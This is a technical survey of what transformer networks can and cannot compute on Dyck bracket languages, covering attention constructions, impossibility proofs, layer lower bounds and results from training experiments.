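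3. Accept if every bracket is marked or passes this check.

Because the vectors contain no position numbers, the number of different vectors does not grow with the length of the string. For example, with four kinds of bracket and one head per layer, three layers can produce at most 5^8 − 1 = 390,624 different vectors, which can be labelled with 19 bits.

This saving depends on the tie-breaking rule, which softmax does not have. *The Transformer Cookbook* describes how to imitate the rule by adding a small term such as j/n to the scores, but the number of bits needed to distinguish those terms again grows like log n.

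### Why unlimited nesting defeats hard attention

A string of N brackets can nest N/2 deep, so without a nesting limit the construction would need N/2 + 1 layers. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no hard-attention network with a fixed number of layers and heads can recognise Dyck languages without a nesting limit, even Dyck-1. This holds for any precision, position encodings and feed-forward networks.

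The proof shows that fixing at most 10 per cent of the input symbols, or any other chosen share, can make such a network's answer depend on at most c of the others, where c does not grow with the input length N.

Hahn constructs these fixed symbols layer by layer. For each head in the first layer, he ranks the positions by the highest score they could reach. He then fixes the symbols at a few highly ranked positions so that they reach those scores, and the head never attends to positions further down the ranking. Each output of the first layer then depends on a bounded number of symbols, so the whole layer can be treated as part of the embeddings. Repeating this step removes the remaining layers one at a time. The number of symbols that matter may rise steeply with each layer, but it does not depend on N. The construction also works for heads that read a neighbouring position, because it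 allows each output to depend on several symbols instead of only its own.

In a Dyck-1 string of 1,000 brackets, the argument sets the first 200 to `(` and the last 200 to `)`, then fixes at most 100 more, which leaves at least 500 free. The free brackets can always complete a valid string, because the 200 opening brackets keep the nesting depth from falling below zero. If the string is long enough compared with c, some free bracket has no effect on the network's answer. Flipping that bracket turns a valid string into an invalid one, but the network gives the same answer for both.

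This argument fails when nesting depth is limited. Hahn notes that the method works only if fixing a certain share of the symbols can never decide whether the string is in the language. In Dyck-(k, D), D + 1 opening brackets in a row make every completion invalid.

The idea of fixing inputs comes from circuit theory. In 1984, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser used it to show that certain circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s. These circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, with a fixed number of levels and a size that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The languages they can recognise form the class AC⁰. Hahn had to find a new way to choose the fixed symbols because the circuit proofs did not seem to extend to networks that compute with real numbers.

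Hao, Angluin and Frank later proved, as Yang and colleagues recount, that hard-attention transformers without masking recognise only languages in AC⁰. This gives another proof of the impossibility result, because a circuit for Dyck-1 could be used to compute parity. Let w be a string of n bits written as brackets, with `(` for 1 and `)` for 0. The circuit's input is n opening brackets, then w, then 2j closing brackets. The nesting depth after w is twice the number of 1s, so the whole string is valid exactly when the number of 1s is j. For example, the bits 101 with j = 2 give the valid string `(((()())))`. Testing every even j and combining the results with an OR gate would compute parity, which is not in AC⁰, so Dyck-1 cannot be in AC⁰ either.

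Soft attention escapes Hahn's theorem because it can average over all positions, as the two-layer recogniser for Dyck-1 does.

### Star-free languages and the number of layers

Dyck languages with a nesting limit are star-free. A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols and the empty string using union, concatenation and complement, without the star operation, which repeats a pattern any number of times. For example, Dyck-(1, 1) is star-free even though its strings repeat `()`, because it contains exactly the strings that do not start with `)`, do not end with `(`, and contain neither `((` nor `))`. By contrast, the language of even-length strings over a single symbol is not star-free.

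Yang and colleagues proved that masked hard-attention transformers without position encodings recognise exactly the star-free languages, provided the masks stop each position from attending to itself. Without this restriction, the network cannot distinguish a repeated symbol from a single one, so it gives `()` and `(()` the same answer. Dyck-1 is not star-free, because every star-free language has a finite automaton and Dyck-1 has none.

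Dot-depth measures how many times the description of a star-free language must alternate between concatenation and Boolean operations. Bhattamishra et al. (2020) note that Dyck-(1, D) has dot-depth D. This suggests that hard attention might need more layers as D grows.

Yang and colleagues proved that adding a layer always allows masked hard attention to recognise more languages. Their example languages consist of strings over a, b and c that contain at least a given number of consecutive a's after every c is deleted. These are not Dyck languages, so the theorem alone does not show that Dyck-(1, D) needs more layers as D grows.

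A lower bound does follow from combining their work with an older theorem in logic, although the combination is an original derivation and not a published result. Yang and colleagues translate k layers, with left and right heads like those above, into formulas of temporal logic that nest the operators "since" and "until" at most k deep. "A since B" is true at a position if B is true somewhere earlier and A is true everywhere in between. There are two ways to spell this out:

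- There is some earlier position with B such that every position between it and the current one has A.
- Some earlier position has B, and for every earlier position without A, there is some position with B at or after it, but before the current one.

The main clause of the first version puts "some" before "every", and the second reverses that order. If we choose the version that fits the surrounding formula, each extra level of nesting adds only one alternation. The same works for "until". A network with k layers therefore corresponds to a formula with at most k + 1 alternating blocks of "some" and "every". Wolfgang Thomas proved in 1982 that a language of dot-depth D needs at least D such blocks, so a network that recognises it needs at least D − 1 layers.

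The cancelling construction's D + 1 layers are therefore at most two more than this kind of network needs. The bound also holds for several bracket types, because a recogniser for Dyck-(k, D) must handle strings that use only one type.

It does not cover networks with position encodings such as i/n, or soft attention, for which a fixed number of layers is enough whatever D is. Bhattamishra and colleagues suspected that trained soft-attention models still generalise well only on star-free languages of dot-depth 1. Their models got every Dyck-(1, 1) string right, including strings longer than those in training, but failed on nearly all the longer strings in Dyck-(1, 2). However, Dyck-(1, 4) was no harder than Dyck-(1, 2). The models did better on it at the training lengths, scoring 90.2 per cent, and about equally badly on longer strings. The failures may therefore have more to do with unfamiliar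 position encodings than with dot-depth.

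## Counting nesting depth, then looking up the matching bracket

The cancelling network needs another layer for each level of nesting. Yao and colleagues also built a network that has two layers whatever the nesting limit, but it generates Dyck-(k, D) rather than recognising it. At each position, it finds the innermost open bracket, which is the only one that may close next.

If d brackets are open, the innermost one is the latest opening bracket that raised the nesting depth to exactly d. Any later opening bracket raised the depth above d, because the depth could only have risen to d again if the innermost open bracket had closed first. The first layer therefore computes the nesting depth at every position, and the second uses these depths to find the bracket.

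### Turning nesting depth into a direction

Like the counting layer for Dyck-1, the first layer computes the depth-to-length ratio d/i at position i. The second layer cannot use this ratio to find the matching bracket, because the same nesting depth gives different ratios at different positions. The nesting depth itself would not work either, because attention scores are dot products, and a query of 1 scores higher with a key of 2 than with a key of 1.

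Yao and colleagues solve both problems by turning each nesting depth into a point on a circle. The feed-forward network computes the pair ((D + 2 − d)/i, d/i), for which it also needs 1/i, from another head or from the position encoding. Layer normalisation then rescales the pair to length one, which removes the factor 1/i. (Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, so the network adds a negated copy of each number to keep the mean at zero.) The result is the point (cos θ, sin θ) with

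θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d)).

For D = 2, the points and their dot products are:

| Nesting depth | Angle | Point | Dot product with 0 | with 1 | with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.949 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 18.4° | (0.949, 0.316) | 0.949 | 1 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 45° | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.707 | 0.894 | 1 |

The dot product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 only if the nesting depths are equal. Otherwise it is below 1 − 1/(10D²), which is 0.975 here.

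The circle needs only two coordinates, however large D is. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a version with a separate, orthogonal vector for each nesting depth. The vectors for two different depths then have a dot product of zero, but they need D + 1 coordinates.

### Finding the innermost open bracket

In the second layer, position i gives each position j up to and including i the score

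20D² × (uᵢ · uⱼ) + 2oⱼ + j/n,

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the points on the circle, oⱼ is 1 for opening brackets and the start token and 0 otherwise, and n is the maximum length. The first term favours positions with the same nesting depth, the second favours opening brackets, and the third favours the most recent position. An opening bracket at the right nesting depth scores more than 20D² + 2, and everything else scores at most 20D² + 1.

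Take the prefix `()[()` with D = 2 and n = 8, which leaves room for one more bracket and an end token. The last bracket is at nesting depth 1 and gives these scores:

| | start | `(` | `)` | `[` | `(` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 80 × dot product | 75.9 | 80 | 75.9 | 80 | 71.6 | 80 |
| 2 if opening | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| j/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
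| Score | 78.0 | 82.25 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 74.2 | 80.75 |

The `[` scores highest, narrowly ahead of the first `(`, which has already closed. The feed-forward network then allows `]`, and also both opening brackets if the nesting depth is below D. If the start token had scored highest, the network would have allowed the end marker instead of a closing bracket. The network also rules out opening brackets when the remaining positions are only just enough to close those already open, as they are here because n is so small. With a larger n, the legal next symbols would be `(`, `[` and `]`.

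(The published formula for the first layer would count the start token as an opening bracket and raise every nesting depth by one. The table counts it as zero, which fits the checks in the final feed-forward network.)

The theorem describes this as a soft-attention network, but the second-layer head uses hard attention. Plain softmax would give the `[` a weight of 0.51 and the first `(` 0.40, so the output would mix the two types. Multiplying every score by 20 raises the weight of the `[` to 0.99. The factor has to grow with n, as in the cancelling network. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) prove a bound in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* which implies that a factor proportional to n is enough, because competing positions further back have even lower scores.

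The vectors need only about log k coordinates, most of which encode the bracket type. A recurrent network that generates the same language needs memory proportional to D log k, because it has to store the types of all open brackets. The transformer can look up the type it needs in the string instead, but its precision must grow like log n and its running time like n².

### Unlimited nesting with two layers

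The same two layers can generate Dyck-k, where nesting has no limit, if n replaces D in the formula for the angle. The network then needs n as an input, and it needs n/i to compute the new angle. A head can supply n/i by averaging values that are n at the start token and 0 everywhere else.

The points now lie much closer together. For n = 1,000, the points for nesting depths 0 and 1 are 0.06 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.9999995. The position term in the score must therefore shrink from j/n to j/n³, or it could outweigh a difference in depth. Each of these numbers still fits in O(log n) bits.

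The feed-forward network also has to test whether two numbers are equal when they may differ by as little as 1/n². It does this with layer normalisation again, rescaling the pair (x, max(0, 1/n² − x)), where x is the difference, or zero if the difference is negative. The first coordinate becomes 0 if x is zero and 1 if x is at least 1/n².

Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find this version. It is also hard to run with softmax, because the scores of two opening brackets at the same nesting depth may differ by only 2/n³. Yang and colleagues calculate that for Dyck-k, multiplying the scores by a factor of order n³ log n is enough.

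### How the construction avoids the Lipschitz argument

Hahn's paper on the limits of self-attention contains a second argument, about soft attention, that seems to rule out such a network. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a constant times the change in its input. Suppose the weights do not depend on n, the position encodings stay bounded, and the operations at each position are Lipschitz continuous. The attention scores are then bounded, so no position can get more than a constant times 1/n of the attention.

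Changing one symbol therefore changes the averages at other positions by at most the order of 1/n. The operations that follow and each later layer multiply this change by at most a constant. For example, if every bracket in a long prefix except the first has been matched, the next closing bracket must be `)` if the first is `(` and `]` if it is `[`. The network's probabilities for the two closing brackets would hardly differ between these prefixes, so its predictions could not stay close to perfect as n grows.

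This argument limits how clearly a network can separate its answers, not how deep a nesting it can handle, and it applies equally to a language with a nesting limit. It does not rule out recognisers whose margin shrinks as the string grows, such as the two-layer recogniser for Dyck-1, whose signal can be as small as 1/n².

Yao and colleagues reply that layer normalisation has no fixed Lipschitz constant. At position 1,000 with D = 2, the pair before normalisation is (0.004, 0) for nesting depth 0 and (0.003, 0.001) for nesting depth 1. After normalisation the pairs are (1, 0) and (0.949, 0.316), which are more than 200 times as far apart. This amplification grows in proportion to the position, so it cancels the factor of 1/n.

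The reply depends on dividing by the vector's true length, however short it is. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition in which the divisor never falls below a constant. If that constant is above zero, the amplification stops growing once the input is long enough. Yang and colleagues list three other ways to avoid Hahn's conclusion: multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with n, letting the position encodings grow with n, and rounding intermediate results.

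### A second layer that averages everything

The second layer does not have to look up one particular bracket. Wen and colleagues studied two-layer networks whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each symbol. They found that such a network can predict the next symbol optimally at every length only if the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel in the second layer.

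Inserting the pair `()` into a prefix many times doesn't change the legal next symbols, but if the two brackets did not cancel, the copies would eventually outweigh everything else. They must cancel whichever later closing bracket is the query, so the difference between their scores must be the same for every such query. Wen and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary if every symbol contributes something to the output. It is also sufficient for suitable first-layer vectors and a large enough feed-forward network.

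Uniform attention meets the condition because all its scores are equal. The level of a bracket pair is the nesting depth just after its opening bracket. The values can have one coordinate for each combination of type and level, with +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for its partner. In `()[()`, both round pairs cancel and only the `[` at level 1 remains. The nonzero coordinates of the average therefore identify the unclosed brackets, and the feed-forward network picks the one at the highest level. So a correct network may show no sign of a stack in its attention weights. This version needs about k × D coordinates, whereas the lookup needs about log k.

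### Recognition with several bracket types

A generator only has to handle prefixes that are still correct. A recogniser must also compare the types at every closing bracket and bring any error to the last position. Yao and colleagues extend their network to this task with a third layer. (Their corollary says "generate", but the proof builds a recogniser.)

The first layer again computes the nesting depth, and its feed-forward network sets an error bit wherever the depth is negative or above D. In the second layer, each closing bracket attends to the most recent opening bracket whose depth equals the depth just before the closing bracket, and the feed-forward network compares their types. In `([)]`, the `)` is matched with the `[` and the `]` with the `(`, so both closing brackets get an error bit. The third layer checks whether any position has an error bit. The construction uses three layers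 for any D.

Yang and colleagues' program for Dyck-k also uses three attention steps in sequence, to count depth, look up the matching bracket, and search for errors. Its lookup is slightly simpler because it doesn't need to favour opening brackets. If both brackets of a pair have the same level, the nearest earlier bracket at a closing bracket's level must be its partner.

Recognition of Dyck-(k, D) is also possible with uniform attention alone. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* contains a program for it in C-RASP, the language of prefix counts and comparisons. The program works in three stages:

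1. Count the opening and closing brackets so far. The difference is the nesting depth, which gives the level of each bracket.
2. For each type and level, count the opening and closing brackets so far. Mark a violation wherever the closing ones outnumber the opening ones, or the nesting depth is negative or above D.
3. Count the violations. Accept if there are none and the final nesting depth is zero.

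The string `(][)` shows why the third count is necessary. All its brackets are at level 1:

| After symbol | `(` | `]` | `[` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Round: opening − closing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square: opening − closing | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Violations so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the end, the nesting depth is zero and the brackets of each type balance. Only the count of violations still shows that the second symbol was wrong.

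The program finds every type error because, as long as the nesting depth stays between 0 and D, opening and closing brackets alternate at each level. All pairs before the first mismatch add equally to both counts, so the mismatched closing bracket has no opening bracket of its own type to balance it.

Each stage counts something that depends on the previous stage, so the three counts are nested and translate into three layers. With one bracket type, there are no types to compare, so two nested counts are enough, as in the program for Dyck-(1, 4) in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026).

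Counting needs more width than looking up. With 128 bracket types and a nesting limit of 15, the second stage keeps 3,840 counts, while a code for the bracket type takes about seven bits. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* proves a similar gap for a simpler task, retrieving one of 2^m stored bits by its key. One softmax head of width m + 2 can do this, but a C-RASP program needs at least on the order of 2^m/m counts. Without a nesting limit, no C-RASP program can recognise Dyck-2.

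### Two layers for two levels of nesting

Recognising Dyck-(k, 2) takes only two layers. The recogniser below was derived for this report and is not a published result. It can merge the first two stages of the C-RASP program because a bracket's level can be worked out from its position.

The nesting depth is odd after every odd position and even after every even position. If the depth stays between 0 and 2, an opening bracket is at level 1 in an odd position and level 2 in an even one. A closing bracket is at level 2 in an odd position and level 1 in an even one.

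If the embedding of each bracket depends on whether its position is odd or even, one layer of uniform attention can keep a separate balance for each type and level. For `([)]` the balances, before division by the position, are:

| After symbol | `(` | `[` | `)` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, level 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square, level 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Round, level 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
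| Square, level 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first feed-forward network marks an error wherever a balance is negative or the total exceeds 2. The second layer averages the errors, as in the recogniser for Dyck-1, and accepts if there are no errors and the final total is zero. These two layers have fixed width and precision that grows like log N, whereas a single layer for the same task must grow almost in proportion to N.

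The first of these two layers can predict the next symbol in Dyck-(k, 2) on its own. If a balance at level 2 is positive, only the closing bracket of that type is legal. Otherwise, when k is 2, both kinds of opening bracket are legal, as is the closing bracket for a positive balance at level 1, or the end marker if no balance is positive. The one-layer bound applies to recognition, which is a different task from prediction, so it does not show that Yao and colleagues' two-layer generator needs its second layer.

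The method fails at three levels of nesting, because opening brackets at levels 1 and 3 are both in odd positions. The prefixes `(([` and `[((` give the same balances, but if a closing bracket comes next, it must be `]` after the first prefix and `)` after the second.

These are the smallest numbers of layers among the constructions so far that keep the width independent of the string length and let the precision grow like log N:

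| Language | Next-symbol prediction | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dyck-(k, 2) with k ≥ 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dyck-(k, D) with k ≥ 2 and D ≥ 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Dyck-k with k ≥ 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last row relies on hard attention, or on softmax attention with scores that grow with the input length. The theorem by Bhattamishra and colleagues covers two bracket types nested at most twice, and the fooling sets for the odd-even split extend its bound to the other languages in the table, including Dyck-1. So no entry in the recognition column can be 1, but these bounds do not show that the last two languages need a third layer.

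## What trained one-layer and two-layer models do

Training may not find the weights that a construction uses, and trained layers may start to fail on inputs much shorter than those the one-layer bound covers. On Dyck-(2, 2), a single trained layer began to fail at a few hundred symbols, a length too short for the bound to apply.

### One layer against two on Dyck-(2, 2)

In 2024, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained models to accept or reject strings of Dyck-(2, 2). The one-layer transformer had a width of 256, and the two-layer transformer had a width of 64. For comparison, they trained an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, and Mamba, a state space model, both of size 64. They trained each model for up to 250,000 steps on batches of 64 freshly generated strings, or up to 16 million strings. Each test used 5,000 new strings.

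The single-layer model was nearly perfect on strings of up to 100 symbols but did poorly on longer ones. The other three models stayed nearly perfect up to 400 symbols, the longest strings in the experiment. The single-layer model also learned much more slowly.

Half of the strings were valid. To make a valid string of length N, the generator picked N − 2 brackets at random within the nesting limit. It then closed any brackets that were still open, or added one more pair if none were. To make an invalid string, it changed a valid one at k random positions, with k between 1 and N/10. At each position it changed either the bracket's type or its direction, with equal probability, so `(` became `[` or `)`. If the result was still valid, it tried again.

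### Why the bound does not explain the failure

For a layer with width 256, one head and 32-bit numbers, the theorem rules out perfect recognition only for strings longer than about 36,000 symbols. The trained layers had four or eight heads, but heads usually share the width between them, so the extra heads change this threshold little. Leaving out the messages Bob does not need lowers the threshold to roughly 17,000 symbols, which is still more than 40 times the length of the longest strings in the experiment. For strings of 400 symbols, the inequality requires a width of only four.

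The layer can also deliver enough bits to the last position to encode the whole string. Its capacity is 256 × 32 = 8,192 bits, and 400 brackets take only 800. But the feed-forward network would then have to do all the checking. The theorem allows this network to be as large as necessary, whereas a standard GPT-2 layer of this width has 1,024 hidden units, which could be one reason for the failure.

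But a layer can do well on this particular test without seeing the whole string, because counting is almost enough. Suppose uniform attention computes one balance for round brackets and one for square brackets, each the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. In a valid string, both balances are zero. Changing a bracket's direction moves one balance by 2. Changing its type moves one balance up by 1 and the other down by 1. Either way, the difference between the balances changes by 2, so an odd number of changes can never cancel out, though an even number sometimes can.

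If both types are equally common, two changes cancel with a probability of about 19 per cent and ten changes with a probability of about 4 per cent. Averaged over all values of k, a layer that knows only the two balances would miss about 5 per cent of the invalid strings at length 100 and 2 per cent at length 400. Since half the strings are valid, it would be right about 98 and 99 per cent of the time. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

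A layer that performs poorly on strings of 400 symbols is therefore doing worse than a single layer can, and the most likely cause is training. Changing one bracket may shift an average over 400 symbols by only 1/400, which is a weak signal to learn from. A two-layer model can strengthen the signal by marking the error in the first layer and attending to it in the second.

Bhattamishra and colleagues noticed similar shortcuts in their tests of whether a string's two halves are equal. If unequal halves differ in exactly one place, counting each symbol is enough to detect the difference. If the halves are random, they differ in about half of all places, so remembering the first few symbols is usually enough. The researchers therefore added a next-symbol version of the task, which needs no invalid strings. Most experiments on Dyck languages also use next-symbol prediction or generation, so they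 provide less evidence about recognition.

### Looking up the open bracket

Successful two-layer predictors often behave like the construction by Yao and colleagues, in which the second layer finds the innermost open bracket. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, observed this behaviour before the construction appeared. They trained two-layer transformers with four heads and width 256 on 32,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, with one to four bracket types and no nesting limit.

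In the second layer, attention was almost hard, with nearly all the weight on one position. After `([]`, for example, the `]` attended to the `(`, which has to be closed next. When no bracket was open, the last bracket attended to a start symbol in front of the string.

Without the start symbol, the models did much worse on strings longer than those in training. These are the percentages of strings with every position right:

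| Model | Dyck-2, 76–100 symbols | Dyck-2, 102–126 | Dyck-4, 76–100 | Dyck-4, 102–126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with start symbol | 93.3 | 58.8 | 93.8 | 72.4 |
| Transformer without it | 14.5 | under 1 | 42.9 | 9.1 |
| LSTM without it | 88.3 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 60.2 |

On Dyck-1, where counting is enough, every model scored almost 99 per cent or more.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured how closely attention followed a stack. A string passed if, after every closing bracket that left another bracket open, some attention head put its highest weight on the bracket that had to be closed next. With the start symbol, all strings at the training lengths passed, as did most longer ones. For strings of 50 to 100 symbols, the pass rate and accuracy correlated at about 0.9 or more.

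Without the start symbol, almost no Dyck-2 strings passed, even at training lengths where the model was nearly perfect. A model can therefore solve the task on short strings without looking up the open bracket. This fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that a correct network may show no sign of a stack in its attention weights. The models that attended to the open bracket did far better on longer strings, but this is a correlation, since nobody in the study altered the attention weights to see whether the predictions depended on them.

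Accuracy also fell as strings nested more deeply. On Dyck-2, the model with a start symbol got about 94 per cent right at depth 10 and about 72 per cent at depth 20. Yao and colleagues suggest that a network has difficulty learning to represent an unlimited range of nesting depths as directions.

### From one layer to ten

In 2021, Yao and colleagues compared transformers with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 layers on Dyck-(8, 10). Each model had one attention head and vectors of length 30. The models trained on strings of up to 700 symbols and were tested on continuing strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols. The score covers only closing brackets, which are the hard part. A prediction counts as correct if the model gives the right type more than 80 per cent of the probability it assigns to all closing brackets.

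Models needed two layers to reach near-perfect accuracy at the training lengths. Adding more layers did not clearly help, and across other Dyck languages a five-layer model did about as well as a two-layer one. A single layer can get some closing brackets right without any lookup, since a closing bracket directly after `(` must be `)`. When the matching opening bracket is further back, the layer has to find it among several candidates. The one-layer size bound does not explain the result, because it applies to recognising Dyck languages, not to predicting closing brackets.

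On the longer strings, the position encoding mattered more than the number of layers:

| Position encoding | Training lengths, two or more layers | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine values | nearly perfect | much worse |
| A learned vector for each position | nearly perfect | much worse |
| The single number i/6000 | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |

As on Shuffle-2, this is probably because the first two encodings are different from those used in training once inputs exceed the training lengths, whereas i/6000 keeps rising. Yao and colleagues also stored i/6000 in a separate coordinate but added the other encodings to the symbol's vector.

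With this encoding, two-layer models scored above 99.9 per cent at the training lengths and above 94 per cent on longer strings for all 16 languages tested, which had up to 128 bracket types and a nesting limit of up to 15. One-layer LSTMs of the same sizes scored below 80 per cent on the three hardest languages. On Dyck-(8, 10), a transformer with vectors of length 20 passed 90 per cent on the longer strings, while an LSTM needed a state of size 40 to do so. This fits the theory for generation, in which a recurrent network needs memory that grows with the nesting limit and a transformer does not.

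### Tests from October 2026

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* uses the same all-or-nothing scoring as the 2020 tests on Dyck-1 and Shuffle-2. Its first series of experiments tested four-layer transformers of width 256 on strings as long as those in training. A language counted as solved at a given length if, for some training-set size up to 65,536 strings, at least one of five training runs got 90 per cent of strings right.

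In the second series, models trained on strings of 8 to 32 bracket pairs and then faced strings of up to 256 pairs. It covered three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position, with five runs each, or 135 models per language. The results were:

| Language | Same length as in training | Trained on up to 32 pairs, tested on up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1, 4) and Dyck-(2, 4) | solved up to 256 pairs | not solved |
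| Dyck-1 | solved up to 64 pairs | solved by one model in 135 |
| Dyck-2 | solved up to 64 pairs | not solved |

The successful Dyck-1 model had four layers, width 128, a start marker and no position encodings. Uniform attention can count brackets at any length under these conditions. Only one run in five succeeded with this design, which shows that training does not reliably find such a solution, even when a simple one exists.

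The failures on Dyck-1 were not random guesses either. In the first series, models trained on 128 pairs or more got between 20 and 33 per cent of strings right. A model that always predicts that the nesting depth will stay above zero until the last bracket would get about 25 per cent right, because about a quarter of the strings have this property. The failing models may have learned little more than this rule.

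Dyck-1 was harder than Dyck-(1, 4) at the training lengths, but in one case performance on Dyck-1 carried over to longer strings. For Dyck-1, a counting layer needs only the sign of the depth-to-length ratio. For Dyck-(1, 4), it must also distinguish 4/500 from 3/500 at position 500, although the training strings contained no ratios this small for those depths.

Yao and colleagues' good results on longer strings do not contradict these failures. Their encoding was a single rising number, unlike any of the nine encodings, and their scoring was much more lenient.

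### Bounded nesting as a building block

Length generalisation, the ability to handle strings longer than those in training, does not depend on how simple a language looks. Earlier results suggested that transformers without position encodings generalise to longer strings on languages that have a program in C-RASP, the language of prefix counts, and fail on others. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) determines which regular languages, the languages that a finite automaton can recognise, have such a program.

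A regular language has a C-RASP program exactly when a chain of automata for the bounded languages Dyck-(1, 1), Dyck-(1, 2) and so on can recognise it. Each automaton in the chain reads the input together with the current states of the earlier ones. Algebraists call this construction a wreath product. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid can decide whether such a chain exists.

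Whether a language has a C-RASP program can depend on small differences. The language of strings built from the blocks `()` and `))((` has one, but the language of strings built from `()` and `(())` does not, even though every string in it belongs to Dyck-(1, 2), which does.

The prefixes `()()(()` and `()(())(` in the second language show why. They contain the same numbers of brackets and reach each nesting depth equally often. Only `)` may follow the first, because its last block has already used its inner pair, while either bracket may follow the second. Totals over the prefix therefore do not distinguish the two cases. In the first language, a block that drops below zero must reach −2 exactly once, so the totals do show how far the block has progressed.

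To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained transformers without position encodings on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The models had to predict the automaton's state at a separator after each symbol, so that they could not simply use the last symbol. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages with a C-RASP program, including Dyck-(1, 1) and Dyck-(1, 2). It collapsed soon after 50 symbols for the others, and ten times as much training data did not change the pattern.

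These results look better than those from October partly because of how the researchers selected models. For each language, they searched over many model sizes, then trained from up to 1,000 random starts, stopping once five models were perfect at the training lengths. Their main results show the best run. The October study made only five runs of each design, and its bounded languages nested four or eight deep. The August results therefore show what training can achieve under favourable conditions, while the October results are a better guide to how often it succeeds.

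The training task may matter too. Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell reported in 2025 that transformers failed to generalise on a class of languages that includes the bounded Dyck languages. Yang and colleagues point out that Li and Cotterell trained their models to accept or reject whole strings, and tested only three languages that have a C-RASP program but lie outside the simplest class. Predicting a state after every symbol gives a model far more feedback than one answer per string, so good length generalisation on state prediction is weak evidence that a recogniser would generalise as well.

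### Pretrained language models

The October study also gave the Dyck tasks to five general-purpose language models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt explained the task and included three solved examples. The models had to list the legal next symbols after every prefix of a string, without any intermediate reasoning. None solved a Dyck task at 128 pairs, whether or not the language limited nesting.

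With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the study's other tasks at the largest size but still failed on Dyck languages. The answer format is probably the cause, as the paper suggests, because a string of 128 bracket pairs requires 257 lists and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether these models can recognise a correctly nested string, which takes only a yes or no. The newest model tested dates from March 2026, so the results do not cover the strongest models at the end of that year.

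## Where the communication argument stops: more layers and unlimited precision

The one-layer simulation works because the key and value at a position depend only on the symbol there, so the player who holds that symbol can compute the position's contribution alone. In a second layer, the keys and values come from the first layer's outputs, each of which depends on symbols from both players. To compute these outputs, the players would have to run the one-layer exchange once for every position. With one head, width 64, 16-bit numbers and an input of 1,024 symbols, that takes more than five million bits, while Alice could send her whole half of the input in 1,024 bits.

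### Equality in two layers

No cleverer protocol can solve this problem in general. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a small two-layer transformer that decides whether the two halves of an N-bit string are equal. It works in three steps:

1. **Copy.** As in the one-layer lookup of a requested position, each position has its own vector of about log N coordinates, nearly at right angles to the others. A position i in the second half uses the vector of position i − N/2 as its query, and the scores are large enough for that position's attention weight to round to 1.
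2. **Compare.** The feed-forward network outputs 1 if the copied bit differs from the bit at position i, and 0 if they agree.
3. **Average.** The second layer averages these results uniformly. The strings are equal if the average is 0, and any mismatch makes it at least 1/N.

For `01100100`, the comparisons give 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the average is 1/8 and the model reports a difference.

The model has two heads, and its width and precision grow like log N, so the product of width, heads and precision grows like (log N)². Two players who each hold half of the input still need N/2 bits to compute the model's answer. Renumbering the positions gives an equally small model for any other equal split. A protocol that works for every two-layer transformer must therefore use at least order N / (log N)² times as many bits as this product. At a million symbols, this factor is in the thousands.

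The argument still fails for two layers when its inputs are restricted to bracket strings. The two-layer recogniser for Dyck-(2, 2) has a fixed width and logarithmic precision, even though the odd-even split of its input requires N − 1 bits of communication.

Bhattamishra and colleagues extended the construction to any function that makes up to N separate checks and compares the number of successes with a threshold. Two layers with k heads are enough if each check depends on at most k fixed positions. Flat strings such as `()[]()` fit this pattern with k = 2. Strings with deeper nesting don't fit it directly, because the position of a bracket's partner depends on the rest of the string.

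### Lower bounds for several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu proved the first unconditional size bound for several layers of soft attention in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (December 2024). The bound applies to decoders, which are transformers with masking. The task is a chain of L lookups. The model looks up a starting number in the first table, then looks up the result together with a number from the query in the second table, and so on through the last table. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, followed by the query.

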